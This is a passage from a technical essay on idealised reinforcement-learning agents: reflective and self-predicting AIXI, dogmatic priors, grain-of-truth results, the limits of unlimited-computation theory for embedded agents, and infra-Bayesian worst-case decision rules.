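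Self-reflective AIXI's on-policy predictions are accurate if its true universe is in the class. Wyeth argues less formally that if the disturbances also give every action some minimum chance of occurring, the agent eventually picks a nearly optimal action. He had hoped to prove the stronger result that an agent sufficiently confident of being this kind of agent acts almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate actions it does not take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

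The island example suggests that this difficulty has no easy solution. An agent that plans its whole future trusts itself to swim but cannot account for radiation. If it instead predicts its future actions, it can account for radiation but may no longer trust itself to swim.

### Does the dogmatic prior carry over?

A grain of truth makes an agent's forecasts accurate on the path it follows, but a dogmatic AIXI's forecasts were already accurate there. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayes-optimal agent with a grain of truth may still explore too little to overcome the bias of its prior. They do not establish whether a prior can make such an agent follow almost any policy, but the original construction seems to carry over.

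The construction needs an environment ρ that copies the agent's mixture ξ but punishes any departure from a chosen deterministic policy π. If a program with the oracle can compute both ξ and π, it can also compute ρ, so ρ belongs to the class. The rest of the argument is unchanged. This does not conflict with Leike's theorem, which covers every prior that a program can approximate from below.

The same trick should work on agents that predict their own actions, provided that ρ gives each action the same probability as ξ does, so that the agent's choices provide no evidence against ρ. Self-AIXI also has a second prior that can go wrong. The agent on the island had correct beliefs about the water, but its false belief about itself was enough to keep it on land.

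A player who knows the rules of a game can sometimes guarantee a minimum expected payoff. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. A Bayesian player will therefore never choose a strategy it expects to win less than half the time, regardless of its beliefs about the opponent. An agent that doesn't know its environment has no such minimum.

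Thompson sampling and the random version of Self-AIXI escape dogmatic priors because they eventually try the forbidden actions, but they also do so when the threat is real. Reflective oracles therefore don't remove the Cartesian agent's choice between trusting its prior and risking its destruction.

### Unlimited computing power

Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the reflective version of AIXI, but they say its main limitation, and a serious one, is that it assumes unlimited computation. Limit-computability does not help much, because a program that converges to the right answer at some unknown time may not give a useful one before the agent has to act. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

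This limitation concerns what makes an agent embedded. A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about others as powerful as itself. But a robot's computer is too small to model its world, so the robot has to decide what to think about, when to stop, and when to use a calculator or a notepad, aids that an agent with AIXI's computing power would not need. Wyeth once hoped to extend the theory of AIXI to such decisions but has concluded that it cannot address them directly.

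He also sees a danger of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a computationally limited universe must itself be limited. Researchers could study what happens as agents get more computing power, but the result may depend on how quickly an agent's computing power grows compared with its world's.

Wyeth defends studying idealised agents by arguing that some problems of embedded agents have nothing to do with limited computation. Examples are radiation that changes a robot's actions and learning from one's own choices. This seems a fair reason to study idealised agents, although the theorems about them do not transfer to a robot that cannot represent its world.

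### Doing without a grain of truth

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can leave some features of the world entirely unspecified. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

The agent in the earlier example can take a safe reward of 0.6 or bet on a fair coin, and its only two hypotheses about the coin are false. If the agent is Bayesian, it bets nearly all the time and averages 0.5. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that the safe reward is 0.6 and the coin may behave in any way, which is true even though it doesn't describe the coin. Under this hypothesis, no way of betting earns more than 0.5 in the worst case, so the agent takes the safe reward.

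The theory aims to guarantee that, if the world's true behaviour belongs to one of the sets, the agent will in the long run earn nearly as much as the best policy could secure in the worst case allowed by that set. A less informative hypothesis gives a weaker guarantee, and a set that allows almost any behaviour guarantees almost nothing. The agent must also explore to learn which hypothesis to rely on, so regret bounds of this kind still have to exclude traps that it cannot recognise in advance.

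Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising for agents with limited computing power, and describes it as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties. But he thinks such algorithms may be poor models of a very intelligent system, which could have found better algorithms, unless its designers built it from the theory.
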